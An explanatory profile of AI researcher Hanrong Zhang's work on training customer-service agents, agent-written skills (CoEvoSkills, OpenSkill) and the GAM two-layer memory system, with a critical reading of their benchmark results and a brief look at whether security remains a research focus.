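Hanrong Zhang was a research intern at Alibaba in Hangzhou from May to August 2025, and in August began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Chicago under Philip S. Yu. The latest known CV, dated June 13, 2026, also lists a student researcher position at Google in Mountain View from May to August 2026. The work was on data synthesis for multimodal agents, which means generating training data for agents that handle images or other media as well as text. The CV predates the planned end of this position and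 lists no publication from Google.

The most recent evidence of the doctoral position is the August 2026 revision of the paper on agent skills, which still lists Chicago as Hanrong Zhang's affiliation. The CV also mentions a side project, Dr. Claw, an open-source workspace where agents help with research from the first idea to the written paper. Hanrong Zhang is one of its core contributors.

### Training customer-service agents at Alibaba

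The Alibaba project used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Customer service is difficult to train this way because a conversation may run for many turns before there is anything to score, and suitable training data is scarce. Hanrong Zhang therefore built simulated environments, including a shop and an airline, where an agent could practice talking to customers and using tools.

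The scores came from what Hanrong Zhang calls a Tool Dependency Graph, which records which tools need something that another tool supplies. An airline agent, for example, might have to look up a customer's account to find the booking number before it could change the booking. A program can use the graph to pick a sequence of calls that would work and generate a conversation in which the customer's request requires those calls. Because the correct sequence is known in advance, the program can check what the agent did without a human judge.

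The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward r is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. In the CV of June 11, Zhang reports significant improvements in tool use but gives no figures. No paper on the CV describes the project, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

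### CoEvoSkills

People write most agent skills (packages of instructions and files) by hand. In tests on *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks in 11 fields, human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, but skills the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average.

*CoEvoSkills* (Hanrong Zhang, Shicheng Fan and colleagues, 2026), originally called EvoSkills, is an attempt to fix this. Zhang and Fan, its two first authors, contributed equally. The team argues that a model rarely gets a complicated skill right on the first try and has no good way to find its mistakes, so they added a second process that tests the work.

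The first process, the generator, receives the task, some background documents and a general guide to writing skills. It writes a procedure and a set of small Python functions, then has to do the task by calling those functions. If the output is wrong, the generator must repair the skill and may not edit the output directly.

The second process, the verifier, is a separate session of the same model. It receives the task, the input data and the output, but not the skill or the generator's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes. It writes and runs automatic tests. When some fail, it sends the generator a list of the failures with likely causes and suggested fixes. The generator then revises the skill, while the tests stay the same.

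Once the output passes every test, the system reruns the skill from scratch on SkillsBench's hidden tests. If the skill fails, the generator and verifier receive only a failure signal, with no details. The verifier then has to write harder tests, and the generator works on the problems they catch. The process allows up to five rounds of hidden tests and 15 repairs.

One task was to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of its star's brightness. The first skill failed all 15 of the verifier's tests. A later version passed them all but failed one of the four hidden tests, because the verifier accepted any period within 1 percent and the hidden test required five decimal places. After a second failure, the generator switched to a search method that models the planet's passage more realistically, and it eventually passed every test. At one point the verifier rejected the generator's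 new answer for differing from its own by 0.00002 days, although the new answer was more accurate.

The figures on the CV match the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had an average pass rate of 71.1 percent on 85 tasks with skills it had developed itself. That is 17.6 points higher, as the CV says, than the 53.5 percent it reached with the human-written skills that come with SkillsBench. The agent passed 30.6 percent without skills and 34.1 percent with skills from Anthropic's own skill-writing tool. GPT-5.2 reached 69.8 percent with skills it had developed itself. The skills Claude wrote also helped six other models on the same tasks. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of them, went from 4.9 to 43.1 percent.

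Hanrong Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people, because human experts organize their knowledge in ways that do not suit a language model. That may be true, but the comparison favored CoEvoSkills. It developed each skill on the same task used to score it, with up to five tries at the tests that decided the score, and kept the version that did best on them. The human-written skills were fixed in advance, and the other automated methods got no such feedback. The experiments also do not show whether a skill helps with a new task of the same kind, which is the usual reason for having one.

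The team's tests of partial versions of the system help explain the gain, though each version was run only once. Giving the agent the background documents without a skill raised the pass rate from 30.6 to 42.4 percent, so the documents alone could account for almost 12 of the 40.5 points that CoEvoSkills gained over the agent without skills. A version with hidden-test results but no verifier reached only 41.1 percent, which is good evidence that the verifier's explanations matter. The team reports no version with a verifier but no hidden tests, which is the version a company would need, since real work seldom comes with such tests.

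The finished skills are not fully reliable either. During development, 75 of the 85 tasks, or about 88 percent, got a perfect hidden-test score at least once, so some skills that passed once must have failed in later runs.

### OpenSkill

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that missing experiment. Hanrong Zhang is the third of its 11 authors, and the two lead authors are at Lehigh University. The system gets the task and its input files, but no background documents and no hidden-test results until the final scoring. It searches the web for knowledge to put into the skill. A separate search finds facts, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, that a verifier bases its tests on.

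The table gives the pass rates on SkillsBench with Claude Opus 4.6 doing the tasks.

| Skills given to the agent | CoEvoSkills paper | OpenSkill paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 25.5% |
| Written by the model in one pass | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| From Anthropic's skill-writing tool | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| Written by people | 53.5% | 44.5% |
| From the paper's own method | 71.1% | 43.6% |

OpenSkill beat every other automated method and nearly matched human-written skills, scoring 42.1 percent with GPT-5.2 against their 44.8 percent. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of CoEvoSkills, because the same human-written skills scored nine points lower in the OpenSkill tests. Still, OpenSkill's gain over no skills was 18.1 points, less than half that of CoEvoSkills. Hidden-test feedback and ready-made documents may well explain much of the difference.

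OpenSkill's verifier is not very accurate. Its verdict was right in 60.7 percent of cases, whereas predicting failure every time would have been right in 51 percent. Only 56.9 percent of the skills it approved passed the hidden tests. Yan and colleagues note that about half of the wrongly approved skills nearly passed, and they consider the verifier good enough to guide how skills are written. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, adding the verifier to the web search raised the score from 80.6 to 82.7 percent. Allowing ten rounds of revision instead of three lowered the score to 78.0 percent, probably because the skills became too closely fitted to the verifier's tests.

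Yang, Gong and colleagues are more skeptical of skills that agents revise themselves. In *SkillOpt*, they argue that such revision is too loosely controlled and does not reliably improve the original skill. They propose training skills with the discipline that engineers use to train a model's weights.

### GAM, a memory in two layers

Hanrong Zhang also shares first authorship of *GAM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with Zhaofen Wu of Zhejiang University. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing. It is about agents that talk to the same people over many sessions. Many existing memory systems write each new remark straight into long-term storage, where passing chatter can confuse separate topics or obscure older facts.

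GAM keeps the ongoing conversation apart from long-term knowledge. Each new remark becomes a point in a small graph, linked to the one before it. A language model checks whether the topic has changed when the session ends, the conversation pauses, or the graph reaches 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words). If it has, GAM summarizes the finished stretch and adds it as a topic to a second graph. GAM then compares the new topic with the five most similar old ones and links it to those that are clearly related. It keeps the original words along with the summary.

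To answer a question, GAM finds the closest topics, adds their neighbors, and looks through the original remarks stored under them. It ranks each remark by how well it fits the question, then multiplies that score by a bonus for each further match:

score = fit × 1.4 (if the time matches) × 1.4 (if the speaker matches) × 1.2 (if the memory passed an earlier consistency check)

For a question about what Anna said last spring, matching both the time and the speaker nearly doubles a remark's score. An irrelevant remark stays near the bottom even with every bonus, because its fit to the question is close to zero.

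Wu and colleagues compared GAM with six other memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. They scored answers by F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. GAM had the best average with all four language models tested. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 43.14, compared with 40.37 for Mem0, the strongest competitor, and with the small model Qwen 2.5-7B it scored 40.00, compared with 35.38 for Mem0. Mem0 was better at questions about time with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because GAM's summaries lose some exact dates. GAM used about 11 percent fewer tokens per question than Mem0 but was slower, at 0.80 seconds compared with 0.51.

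The second benchmark, LongDialQA, uses scripts of television comedies, and every system did badly on it. GAM again had the best averages, of only 7.36 to 12.55. The paper highlights GAM's 86 percent lead over a system called MemoryOS with Qwen 2.5-7B, but its lead over Mem0, which did better than MemoryOS, was 22 percent.

Separating the two layers seems to help. Without the topic-based switch between them, the LoCoMo score with Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 40.00 to 32.58. But GAM's memory still gets worse as it fills up. In a test of growing conversations, F1 fell from 0.65 after three sessions to 0.48 after 27.

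Hanrong Zhang was also one of 16 core contributors to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Yongfeng Zhang worked on too. The survey sorts 218 papers by where an agent's memory is stored, how it functions, and whether it serves the user or the agent's own learning. Huang and colleagues treat skills as a kind of memory, since both let an agent reuse what it learned from earlier work.

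### Is security still a main subject?

Security is no longer the main subject of Hanrong Zhang's published work, though it remains a stated interest. A spring 2026 copy of Zhang's homepage lists five agent-related interests: training, tool learning, data synthesis, reinforcement learning and, last, "Agent Safety and Security". The first group of papers on an earlier CV was headed "Trustworthy Machine Learning". The heading is gone from the June 2026 CV, but ASB is still the first paper listed.

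An attacker could tamper with both skills and memories, and ASB included an attack on stored plans. The 2026 papers say little about this. *CoEvoSkills* does not discuss malicious skills, and it cites ASB only in a list of works on the general progress of agents. In their limitations section, Yan and colleagues warn that web sources may be "noisy, outdated, or contradictory" and call for checks on where information comes from, but they do not mention deliberately poisoned pages.

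The GAM paper often uses "contamination" of memory to mean stray or confused information, not an attack. It cites a study of deliberate memory corruption, but as a source on topics running together. Its results cannot show how GAM would cope with an attacker, because LoCoMo contains no attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) makes the same point about memory benchmarks of this kind.

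The paper's ethics section is mostly about privacy and mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter could block sensitive details just before they enter long-term memory, and that users could inspect and delete individual topics. They describe these features as useful for safety but not complete solutions, and they did not test them.
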